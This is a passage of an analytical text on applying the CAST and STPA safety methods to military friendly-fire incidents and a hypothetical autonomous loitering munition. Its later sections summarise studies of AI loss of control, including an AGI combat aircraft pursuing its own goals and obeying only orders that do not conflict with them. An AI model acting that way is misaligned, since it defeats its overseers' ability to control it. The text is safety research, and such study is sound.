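A stricter condition would have let the battery engage ballistic missiles but required a second source to confirm any apparent anti-radiation missile before the battery fired on it. Because the relay was too slow to provide confirmation in time, this would in practice have left the battery without a defence against anti-radiation missiles. Commanders could have seen that drawback in advance, as with the Australian Navy's "ship stoppers". Without the condition, the risk passed to aircrews who did not know about it.

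### Two commands over one airspace

The division of command resembled the one over northern Iraq in 1994. The land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's air-defence units, while the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence. The two chains of command met at the combined headquarters. In 2003 liaison staff worked in both headquarters and at a local control centre, whereas in 1994 the officer who coordinated the two sides had left and nobody had replaced him.

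Despite this, the published speeds and heights for approaching Ali Al Salem did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or which areas their missiles covered. The Tornado followed these procedures. According to the inquiry, it might have taken a different route if they had accounted for the batteries.

McCarthy concluded that the liaison had been ineffective, but he could not tell why from the reports. He recommended safe-passage corridors for returning aircraft, and said every system in the theatre should be able to display and comply with them. For a battery without a data link, someone would still have to deliver the corridors and enter them by hand, so this protection would probably have had the same gap as the Mode 1 codes.

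### A rare threat in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, assessed Patriot's performance in the war. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. The board considered this a substantial success.

Patriot was also involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two, batteries classified coalition aircraft as missiles, one anti-radiation and one ballistic, and fired at them. Three aircrew died. In the third, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

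About 60 batteries were deployed, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very improbable errors could cause accidents. If, for illustration, there were five million observations and the software wrongly classified one in a million as a missile, it would have produced five false alarms alongside nine real missiles, and more than a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew told that the software was right 999,999 times out of a million would still have had good reason to doubt any particular alarm. An alarm for an anti-radiation missile may have deserved even less trust, since the board's public summary mentions no attack by a real one.

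Patriot's designers built it for heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would be real and crews would have little time to question them. Training crews to trust the software made sense under those conditions. In Iraq, friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one, but the training had not changed to match. Leplat called this kind of mismatch asynchronous evolution.

The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. More authority alone would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew could already choose not to fire but lacked a reason to hold back. The board observed that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, because air-defence systems shared much less information than people tended to assume.

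It also reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix. People had known about the hazard, but in Rasmussen's terms, the commitment to deal with it was missing.

The poor identification results in exercises would have been useful material for CAST's eighth step, which looks for movement towards higher risk. McCarthy reports them, but at that step he names only the Tornado's transponder fault, the missing Mode 1 codes and the missing link. Repeated identification failures without a lasting repair are much closer to gradual drift than a transponder losing power or a shipment arriving late.

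### What CAST added to the British inquiry

The British inquiry looked beyond the operators, which Leveson complained that many inquiries fail to do. The Ministry of Defence's summary says the Patriot crew complied with their rules of engagement, and McCarthy reports that the inquiry found no fault with the crew. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves, the criteria, the crew's training and the routing of aircraft. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

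CAST mainly added questions about who could have dealt with these factors. The inquiry found that the criteria were too broad. McCarthy then asked who could have narrowed them, which led him to the unused radio relay. The air force commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft's transponder checked after take-off. McCarthy proposed repeating the check whenever a new authority took control of an aircraft, and called for an investigation into why nobody had reported the Tornado's silence during the mission. He also noted that ground crews would presumably test a transponder with the codes they had just loaded. Such a test can show that the equipment works but not that the codes are right.

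It is hard to tell how much of this was new. The inquiry made twelve recommendations, but the public summary prints only five, so some of McCarthy's ideas may be among the other seven. Of the thesis's five references, only the Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* and the Defense Science Board's report, whose full version is classified, deal with the accident or the war. The Ministry says it writes such summaries in non-technical language for non-specialists.

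McCarthy cites no interviews of his own, so he often infers what people believed. For example, he says the battalion may have thought the identification system would be sufficient. This is plausible, but he overstates his findings when he concludes that the analysis "uncovered the rationale" for many decisions.

The inquiry was limited because the board was British and the weapon was American. None of the published recommendations directly changes Patriot. One is that British liaison officers at the American headquarters follow up on what the United States did after its own report. Britain knew about the broad criteria and had good reason to want them narrowed, but had no means of doing so.

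McCarthy also did not apply one of his four constraints to the shootdown. He required a way to end an engagement after a mistaken launch, but never asked whether the Patriot crew had one. Twenty-one years after the shootdown, US Navy investigators had to consider how quickly anyone could order a ship to stop firing at its own side.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected, and the second narrowly missed another jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page inquiry a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting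 Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* report its findings in detail.

Much of what the investigators found resembles the Tornado case. The cruiser's identification system was not working, and the people on watch did not know it. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had failed repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening. The system had tagged the jets as "unknown", and observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Information about the faulty equipment had not properly gone up the chain of command.

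The cruiser commanded the air defence of the carrier's group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser did not help plan that night's air strikes. The air-defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's plan for defending the group, and some of the units involved never received it. As in Kuwait, the people who planned the aircraft's return had not coordinated it well enough with those who might shoot at the aircraft.

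In Kuwait the software had labelled the aircraft hostile, whereas the cruiser's crew saw contacts marked "unknown" and concluded that they were missiles. Removing the hostile label from a display therefore doesn't prevent this kind of mistake if the crew expects an attack and believes that no friendly aircraft are still in the air.

After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the officer in charge of the battle watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet. But the delay also endangered a third jet, which the crew had targeted but did not fire at.

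The Navy was harder on the cruiser's captain than the British had been on the Patriot crew. Its inquiry found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him, but also found that action at multiple levels could have prevented the decision. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators found people at fault up and down the chain of command, partly for relying too much on the ship's technology. The fleet commander wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk accumulated in the group. The captain was trying to control the engagement with a wrong process model, and his team could not correct it.

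The Navy's public statement is much narrower than its inquiry. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough, and a lack of cohesion in the group, but leaves out the equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system. The cruiser's crew had seen the identification system fail repeatedly before that night, and the group had done almost nothing about it.

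## Hazard analysis before use

The crew of the Gettysburg had seen the ship's identification system fail before the night it shot down the jet, but other weaknesses show no signs before an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Navy pilot who was helping to ferry missiles. In a planned test, he aimed at the aircraft in front of him and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead. The designers had intended the software to make such substitutions, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew this.

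Engineers use STPA, the counterpart of CAST for accidents that have not happened yet, to look for such features in advance. Leveson and Thomas, whose handbook sets out the procedure, recommend starting while the design is still little more than a concept, because late changes are expensive. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would rule those hazards out.
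2. Draw the control structure.
3. Identify the control actions that would be unsafe, and the circumstances that would make them so.
4. Work out scenarios that explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe order might have no effect.

A hypothetical weapon illustrates how these steps work for an organization. Suppose an army buys a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into the target. Its software has learned from examples to recognize armoured vehicles. A brigade commander decides where and for how long crews may use it. A crew of two launches the munition and operates a switch that lets it select and attack vehicles without a further human decision. While the switch is off, the munition only circles. The manufacturer sends a software update every few months, and an approval board in the defence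 ministry decides whether to put it into service.

### Whose deaths count as a loss

Leveson and Thomas define a loss broadly, so that it can include anything the stakeholders would find unacceptable to lose. Analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The ministry's list for the munition might read:

- L-1: Death or injury of civilians.
- L-2: Death or injury of the army's own or allied soldiers.
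- L-3: Death or injury of enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.
- L-4: Failure to stop enemy armoured vehicles.

The list leaves out the enemy soldiers who are still fighting from those vehicles, because the army is buying the munition to kill them. The procedure can be applied even to a system whose purpose is killing, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to treat a state as a hazard if the system has to be in that state to do its job. They give the example of an aircraft in flight, which could lead to a loss even though aircraft are built to fly. The same rule applies to a munition diving at an enemy tank.

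Someone still has to decide which deaths to list as losses, and STPA does not help with that decision. Leveson and Thomas say that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. They list users, producers, customers and operators as example stakeholders, followed by "etc.", so people living where the munition operates would have to fall under the "etc." Analysts trace each hazard, unsafe action and scenario back to a loss, so if the ministry omitted L-3, its analysts would have no reason to ask what the munition does when a tank crew climbs out to surrender.

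Counting only deaths that nobody intended appears to avoid the decision. CNA (2018), an American research organization, recommended that the Geneva talks focus on reducing "inadvertent engagements" rather than on process matters such as human control. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, similarly set out to prevent the inadvertent detonation or launch of a nuclear weapon. Her second aim was to make it possible to intervene after a release by anyone, intentional or not.

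However, intention is a poor dividing line for the munition. Suppose a commander expects that an attack on a tank will also kill two farmers in the next field, and orders it anyway. The law of armed conflict permits some such attacks, provided that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An analysis limited to inadvertent engagements would leave out the farmers' deaths because the commander foresaw and accepted them, but they plainly count under L-1. Leveson's slides, *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, define an accident as an "undesired and unplanned event" but also include intentional events. Presumably she means events that somebody else planned, such as sabotage, but her definition doesn't specify whose desires and plans count.

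Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down any losses they have deliberately excluded. The ministry would then have to state in writing that its analysis excludes, for example, civilians whose deaths a commander has accepted as proportionate. This would not improve the decision, but it would make it harder to hide, because a parliamentary committee could read the statement and ask who had agreed to it.

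The losses can also conflict. Keeping the munition switched off protects the farmers but may let a tank reach the army's own troops. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank the losses. A ministry that ranks L-4 above L-1 will accept different controls from one that ranks L-1 higher.

### From hazards to a control structure

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are as bad as they can be. It has to be something that the designers and operators can influence. They cannot stop farmers from driving to their fields, so that is part of the surroundings. For the munition, a permitted target is an armoured vehicle whose enemy crew is still fighting, and the hazards are:

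- H-1: The munition attacks something other than a permitted target. [L-1, L-2, L-3]
- H-2: The munition attacks a permitted target while people it should spare are within reach of the blast. [L-1, L-2, L-3]
- H-3: The munition does not attack a permitted target in its area. [L-4]

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to use words such as "unintended" and "accidental" when defining a hazard, because these words do not specify the state to prevent. By this rule, "inadvertent engagement" is not precise enough to be a hazard.

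Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 gives the constraint that the munition must not attack anything except a permitted target. Analysts can also write constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. For example, if the munition starts to dive at something other than a permitted target, someone must notice and stop it.

The second step is to draw the controllers that must enforce these constraints. The feedback column in this table shows what each controller in the invented army receives.

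| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval board | Ensure that software in service attacks only permitted targets | Approve, restrict or withdraw a version | Manufacturer's test report |
| Brigade commander | Choose areas and times that keep others out of danger | Set area, duration and number of munitions | Intelligence, crews' mission reports |
| Crew | Allow attacks only when conditions are right | Switch attacks on or off | Video, the software's labels |
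| Munition software | Find and attack permitted targets | Dive or keep circling | Camera, position |

The higher rows of a control structure have authority over the lower ones, but the lower ones may not obey. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow in the structure shows only that a way of sending an order or a report exists or is planned. This warning is useful for an army, where people can easily look at an organization chart and assume that an order has already had its effect.

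They also describe how to work out what feedback a controller needs. Analysts start with a responsibility and ask what the controller must determine to carry it out, and then what information it needs to determine that. In their main example, a computer that pulses an aircraft's brakes during a skid must detect the skid, so it needs to receive the speed of the wheels.

By the same reasoning, the approval board needs to know which objects the software confuses with armoured vehicles, and whether any of them are present where the army uses the munition. The test report may cover the first point, but nothing in the table covers the second. Leveson and Thomas say that simply drawing the diagram can make a flaw like this "painfully obvious". Analysts may still miss it, particularly if the board has worked this way for years, but the later steps give them another chance to find it.

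### Four ways an action can be unsafe

In the third step, analysts check each control action for the four kinds of mistake Leveson described in STAMP. For each kind, they state the circumstances that would make the action unsafe and the hazard it would lead to. They need to state the circumstances because an action that was always unsafe would not belong in the design. The next table shows this analysis for one action by the crew and one by the approval board.

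| Type | Crew: allow attacks | Approval board: approve a version |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The crew keeps attacks off while enemy tanks approach its own troops. [H-3] | The board does not approve a correction while crews are using a version that mistakes fire engines for armoured vehicles. [H-1] |
| Wrongly given | The crew allows attacks while its own army's vehicles are in the area. [H-1] | The board approves a version that mistakes tractors under tarpaulins for armoured vehicles, while brigades are fighting in farmland. [H-1] |
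| Badly timed | The crew allows attacks before refugees have left the road. [H-2] | The board approves a version before crews have learned what it changes. [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | The crew leaves attacks on after villagers have returned to their fields. [H-2] | The board leaves an approval in force after a brigade has moved to surroundings that the tests did not cover. [H-1] |

Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe action in the analysis even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard may not work. The entries in the right-hand column therefore stay, even if the crew can always switch attacks off. Under this rule, analysts cannot rely on the last person in the chain to fix every problem higher up, so the board has to avoid a bad approval even if the crew might later make up for it.

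A version stays in service until somebody withdraws it, so the board's approval is a continuing action that can last too long. This last entry for the board is easy to overlook because an approval has a date and a signature, which make it look like a single event.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, meaning that no fifth exists. Analysts who know all four types may still overlook circumstances that make an action unsafe, such as the presence of a tractor under a tarpaulin. They may find such circumstances more easily if someone on the team has used the weapon or lived on a farm.

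### A missing controller appears

The fourth step is to explain how an unsafe action could occur. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: a physical controller may break down, a controller may have a bad procedure for deciding, it may receive an unsafe order from another controller, or it may have a wrong process model. Physical breakdown applies to computers more than to committees, but the approval board could have any of the other three problems. Its procedure may be to approve every version that finds more tanks than the last one. A minister may order it to approve an update within two days because a battle is going badly. Or its members may be mistaken about where the munition is being used.

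One example illustrates both the last possibility and the entry about an approval that stays in force too long. The manufacturer tested the current version in a desert, where the brigade was fighting, and the board approved it. In spring the brigade moves to farmland, but the board leaves the approval in force because its members believe the brigade is still in the desert. The software labels a tractor under a tarpaulin as an armoured vehicle, the crew sees a large covered shape with that label, and the munition kills the farmer.

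This scenario is not finished, because Leveson and Thomas require analysts to explain why any information it depends on was missing. In this army, reports about where brigades are fighting go to the operational headquarters. The approval board belongs to the procurement side of the ministry, and it meets when the manufacturer submits an update, not when a brigade moves to new surroundings. The brigade commander has a munition that has a valid approval and, according to its manual, recognizes armoured vehicles. The manufacturer knows that its tests included no tractors, but the brigade's movements are secret, so it does not know where the munition will be used.

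The analysts ask who has to review an approval when the surroundings change, and find that nobody does. Everyone in the scenario has followed the rules, but no one was ever assigned this duty. This is the simplest type of missing controller, and the analysts found it without waiting for an accident.

The ministry would have to assign the duty and also provide the information, because a board told to be more careful would still not know where the brigade was. For example, each approval could state the surroundings covered by the tests and lapse when a brigade takes the munition elsewhere. The brigade would then have to ask the board before using it again. If the request got lost, the munition would stay switched off, whereas a lost message currently leaves it switched on. The new rule has a drawback under L-4, since the brigade may come under attack while waiting for an answer.

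Analysts also have to consider orders that are correct but have no effect. The board might learn about the tractors and withdraw the version, but a crew without a data link, like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, could keep using it.

Thomas has since revised the fourth step, and his slides (Thomas, 2024) present a new way to construct scenarios that he says has been in testing for eight years. Analysts can begin with general scenarios before the detailed design exists and add particular causes later. This order seems more natural for an organization, since a ministry can ask how its approval board might be misinformed long before it knows which sensors the munition will have.

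### An enemy who studies the controls

Every failure in the example so far could happen without anyone intending it. Accident models grew out of work on reactors, ships and aircraft, where hazards in the surroundings, such as ice forming on a wing, do not adapt to defeat the safeguards. An enemy who finds out what the munition attacks, however, will try to make it attack something else or nothing at all.

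William Young and Leveson presented STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA for security, in 2013. Analysts using STPA-Sec begin with the losses and the control structure, as in a safety analysis, whereas people who protect computer networks often begin with possible attackers and ways to keep them out. They treat an attack as one more reason why control might fail. In the fourth step of STPA, as described in the 2018 handbook, analysts also ask whether an adversary could have produced each flaw in a procedure, signal or order, for example by faking, altering, blocking or reading a message.

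For the munition, this question adds several scenarios:

- The enemy covers tractors with tarpaulins on purpose, so that the munition wastes its warheads and kills farmers, which also damages the army's reputation.
- The enemy jams the video link. The crew, which expects the picture to return in a moment, leaves attacks on.
- The enemy blocks the crew's order to switch attacks off.
- A spy obtains the manufacturer's test report and learns which disguises make a tank look like a lorry.

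STPA suits this problem better than methods that combine the failure rates of separate parts. Those methods work only if failures occur at random, and an enemy who has found a weakness will use it every time. Analysts using STPA consider the worst case, so they do not have to estimate how often a tarpaulin covers a tractor before listing that scenario. They can rank the scenarios by the losses that might result, but STPA does not show which are most likely. This is a limitation because an inventive enemy can produce more deceptions than any ministry can guard against.

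Some weaknesses of the software itself are worth checking first. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose questions about software that works with people, including how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. They point out that deliberate attacks on modern AI exploit this instability. For example, an enemy could easily deceive a munition if a few strips of tape on a lorry's roof changed how it classified the lorry.

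*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticizes STPA-Sec for neglecting matters that are critical for security but not for safety, such as keeping data confidential. The stolen test report is an example, since copying it does not itself kill anyone. The 2018 handbook partly addresses this criticism because its sample losses include sensitive information and its questions about adversaries include disclosure. Safety and security are also harder to separate than usual for a weapon, because an enemy who knows the test results can use them later to get people killed.

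A bigger difficulty is that the enemy reacts to how the army acts on the results. If the ministry forbids attacks within 300 metres of a clinic, the enemy may park its tanks beside clinics. That would be unlawful, but the analysts can hardly rely on the enemy to obey the law. An analysis that the ministry completed in March may therefore be out of date by June, even if the munition and the army's procedures have not changed.

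The crews will probably be the first to see tanks beside clinics or suspicious tarpaulins in the fields. Unless someone is responsible for reporting these sightings to the approval board, the board's process model will become outdated, as it did when the brigade moved. STPA-Sec helps analysts find more scenarios of this kind, but the army still has to repeat the analysis whenever the enemy changes its behaviour.

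### When several controllers share a weapon

Real weapons often have more complicated control structures than the munition. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, present an early method of this kind for the US Ballistic Missile Defense System. The system was meant to stop missiles in every phase of flight and combined elements that had been developed separately. Each element's developers could have done their work well and still made different assumptions about what the others would do.

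Ordinary STPA has a weakness here, because analysts usually examine one control action at a time. Two actions may each be safe and yet be dangerous in combination. Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT in 2024, extends the method to deal with this. In STPA-Teaming, as he calls it, analysts look for unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers, especially where authority has gaps, overlaps, transfers or mismatches. If two crews share the munition, these could take the following forms:

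- Gap: The first crew stops watching the munition at noon, and the second crew starts at five past.
- Overlap: The first crew switches attacks off. The second crew takes this for a fault and switches them on again.
- Transfer: The first crew hands over the munition without mentioning the refugees on the road.
- Mismatch: According to the plan the second crew is in charge, but only the first crew has a working radio link.

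In the first case, each crew may have kept to its own schedule, so an analyst who reads the schedules one at a time will find nothing wrong. The transfer resembles the 1994 handover of the Black Hawks that controllers aboard the AWACS missed.

The number of combinations grows quickly, from four for two crews with one on-off switch each to 1,024 for ten such switches, even ignoring timing. Kopeikin uses an algorithm that groups similar combinations so that analysts can deal with general cases before particular ones. He also describes nine ways controllers work together, such as coordinating with one another and changing who has authority, and uses them to look for the causes of unsafe combinations.

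He tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis had missed. This is encouraging, but the inventor of a method is usually its most skilled and motivated user, and a second analysis of any complicated system will probably find something new. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, another thesis supervised by Leveson, Bishop applied STPA-Teaming to a concept for a military laser link between aircraft. She found that flaws in coordination, as well as failures of individual components, could cause the aircraft to lose contact.

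Evidence that coordination problems occur in practice comes from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, drew on observations from a certification programme in which operators flew missions with several drones. They saw communication degrade, people become unsure of their roles, and operators and autonomous drones work towards different ends. They analysed these problems with STPA-Coordination, another extension for shared control, which Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2026) also use in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*. The Norwegian observations show that analysts have good reason to look for such problems, but not that STPA-Coordination would have predicted them.

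In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to classify the ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. Their model places human controllers above a process that includes an AI, much like the crew and its munition. They excluded systems with no single controller, systems controlled jointly by people and AI, and people who deliberately subvert control. They also left out the management and regulatory levels, except to note how they affect the constraints the controller receives.

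These were reasonable ways to keep a first study manageable, and Barrett and colleagues state them clearly. But their model leaves out the approval board, the brigade commander and the enemy. This matters in one of their own scenarios, where the controller has no adequate safety constraints to enforce because regulators have been too slow or too vague, or because no single actor feels responsible for setting any. The scenario describes a missing higher-level controller, but the model doesn't include the levels needed to identify who that controller should have been.

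They also suggest that drawing a control structure may be useful even for an AI so capable that nobody could control it, because doing so could show designers that they should not build the system. Few weapons programmes include a step at which a recommendation not to build would be welcome.

### An aircraft with goals of its own

The munition's software has one narrow task. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) imagined a much more capable weapon, an uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). No such aircraft existed, so they had no accidents to learn from.

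Researchers used two methods that, like STPA, start from a model of the working system and then disturb it. In the first, analysts draw a diagram of the system's purposes, values, functions and equipment, and ask what would happen if each item failed. The second is based on EAST, a way of describing command and control. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* explains that EAST represents a system as three networks: the tasks, the communications between people, and the information they use. Analysts break the links one after another. For example, they might suppose that a warning about civilians never reaches the aircraft, then trace the effects.

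Salmon and colleagues sorted the resulting risks into five classes: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Sub-optimal performance means the aircraft does its job badly, and they thought existing defence design processes could manage most of these risks. Enfeeblement usually means that people lose abilities because they rely on a machine. They considered only goal alignment and super-intelligence new to conventional safety management.

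*It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same group, explains why these two matter most. It found that the most critical risks arose when the AI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values or became too intelligent for people to manage, not when it performed poorly.

The researchers imagined the aircraft as potentially super-intelligent, so it is not surprising that they found super-intelligence risks. The number of classes also depends on how they sorted their results. But the finding about goals is relevant to STPA, because Leveson and Thomas's four reasons for an unsafe action do not explicitly include a controller whose goals differ from those its designers intended. Barrett and colleagues treat this case as an error in the human controller's process model, in which the human assumes that the AI shares its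 designers' goals when it actually obeys only orders that don't interfere with its own goals. This fits the method, although an accurate process model would not by itself give the human controller a way to stop the AI.

Goal alignment is also not an entirely new problem, because it already arises at higher levels of control. The maker of Vioxx had a goal that conflicted with its duty to watch for harmful effects, and the Australian Air Force put keeping the F-111s flying ahead of its workers' health. With autonomous weapons, the machine at the bottom of the hierarchy can now have the same problem. Even the loitering munition could have a mild version of it. If the manufacturer trains an update mainly to find more tanks, and the approval board's procedure rewards this, the software may become more likely to mistake tractors for tanks without anyone having chosen that.

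Salmon and colleagues proposed three groups of controls: on the developers of the AI, within the AI itself, and in the wider sociotechnical system. Two of these groups act on people and organizations, and much of that work must happen long before a crew receives the aircraft.

### When more missions look dangerous

The remaining study, *Operationalizing Meaningful Human Control in MUM-T*, compares risk ratings for the same simulated missions. MUM-T refers to teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Nikos Vasiliadis, a pilot in the Hellenic Air Force, and Dokas presented the study in slides in March 2026. Air forces normally rate a planned mission as low, medium or high risk before deciding whether and how to fly it. Vasiliadis and Dokas suspected that the usual ratings were too optimistic for formations that mix people with AI.

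The smallest formation has four aircraft, with a human mission commander and an AI that leads one pair. A larger formation has eight, with an AI as the commander's deputy. In a third version, the human commander of the eight aircraft can no longer command, which would leave the AI deputy as the obvious successor. A plan for such a mission would need to establish whether anyone on the ground could take over, and how quickly.

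Vasiliadis and Dokas rated the missions using both the usual procedure and an extended one that draws on STPA, STPA-Sec and a related technique for identifying early warning signs.

| Rating | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| Medium risk | 29.2% | 42.6% |
| High risk | 12.5% | 25.0% |

About a quarter of the missions moved out of the low-risk group. Vasiliadis and Dokas call each of these a "False Green", after the colour for low risk, and count 43 of them. They attribute part of the change to friction between people and AI, which the extended procedure captures.

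However, a higher rating does not prove that a mission is more dangerous, because any procedure that considers more ways for a mission to go wrong will tend to produce higher ratings. Vasiliadis and Dokas describe the increase from 12.5 to 25 percent as a doubled detection rate, but comparing the ratings does not show which missions were truly high-risk, and a detection rate can't be calculated without knowing that. A better test would have crews fly the missions in a simulator and compare both sets of ratings with what happened. It would also have to count the missions that the extended procedure rated high-risk but that went well, since commanders who see many such warnings may begin to ignore them.

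## How states arrange control on paper, and where controllers are missing

Long before an air force rates the risk of a mission, governments write down who may approve a weapon, who sets the rules for its use and who reports on the results. An analyst can read these documents as a control structure, though, like an STPA diagram, they show only what somebody has planned. Australia and the United States have published enough about autonomous weapons for an outsider to reconstruct most of theirs, and three researchers have done something similar for the Netherlands.

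### Australia's nine stages

In March 2019 Australia submitted a paper on its "system of control" to the UN expert group in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that archives documents from the talks, lists it as *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, explains the idea with the example of a soldier's rifle. A government decides to buy the rifle, testers confirm that it performs as expected, and lawyers check that the army can use it legally. Instructors then teach soldiers its limits, and commanders decide when they may fire it. Australia holds that human control of an autonomous weapon builds up in the same way. Nobody would need to intervene after the decision to deploy the weapon, as long as people had made the right choices about its design and use beforehand.

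*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) lists the nine stages. Their names describe activities but not who carries them out, so the other columns of this table are an interpretation based on how armed forces usually divide such work.

| Stage | Likely controller | Control action | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Government and parliament | Laws, priorities for what to buy | Reports on operations, inquiries |
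| 2. Design and development | Procurement office, manufacturer | Requirements, technical limits | Trial data |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers, legal reviewers | Pass, restrict or reject the weapon | Test results, developer's data |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The service that will use it | Accept the weapon, qualify operators | Results of exercises |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Operational planners | Choose this weapon or another | Known limits, intelligence |
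| 6. Weapon use parameters | Commander | Set area, duration and targets | Intelligence, weapon's settings |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Unit commander | Clear the crew for this mission | Rehearsals |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Government, force commander | Rules of engagement, targeting directives | Mission and incident reports |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Unit and headquarters | Send corrections to earlier stages | Damage assessments, weapon's records |

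After-action evaluation, the ninth stage, is the feedback loop that is supposed to connect all the stages. Sanders notes that decades may pass between the first idea for a weapon and its deployment, so the people who wrote the requirements may have retired before a correction reaches them. Some earlier stages produce their own feedback, such as test results, but only after-action evaluation can show what the weapon did in a war.

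Limits set at one stage also have to reach the people working on later ones. Suppose testers find that a weapon confuses buses with military trucks in heavy rain, and the legal reviewers approve it for dry weather only. Three years later, a planner chooses the weapon for a mission in the rainy season. The restriction works only if the planner knows about it or the weapon's software enforces it. Sanders says Australia must specify how later stages enforce the limits set by earlier ones, and warns that this will require much more detailed rules of engagement than conventional weapons do.

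The reviewers also lack an agreed standard to apply. They can measure how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance, but for an autonomous weapon they must decide how reliably it has to recognize permitted targets, and whether it can abort an attack when something else enters the area its warhead would damage. Some legal judgments also depend heavily on circumstances at the time of the attack. Whether attacking a bridge would do excessive harm to civilians, for example, depends on how much the bridge matters that day and who is crossing it. Sanders suggests that a control at the programming or deployment stage could prevent the weapon from being used where nobody can adequately assess these circumstances.

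In Sanders's view, the system's main strength is that it describes what a modern military already does when it buys weapons and uses force, so people understand it and can comply with little extra burden. This is also its weakness, because a government could adopt the system without giving any particular thought to autonomy. People at each stage may also assume that legal compliance is someone else's responsibility, so several controllers can each end up relying on the others.

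Australian defence scientists have proposed a partial remedy. Their *Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Devitt helped to write, includes a table of ethical risks in which project managers name the person responsible for each. For higher-risk projects, the contractor must also write a formal plan for managing legal and ethical risks. This would help with duties that nobody has assigned. But the method is for people running development projects, and a risk such as the rainy season becomes acute years after the project team has disbanded. Devitt and Copeland also note that the method was not official government policy.

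### Two gates in Washington

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomous weapons through directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued it as deputy secretary in November 2012, and as of March 2026 its most recent revision was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), applies to the whole department, including the military services and the commands that conduct operations. It requires senior officials to review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the usual testing and legal review.

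| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretaries for policy and for research, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approve or refuse development | Design, test plans, preliminary legal review |
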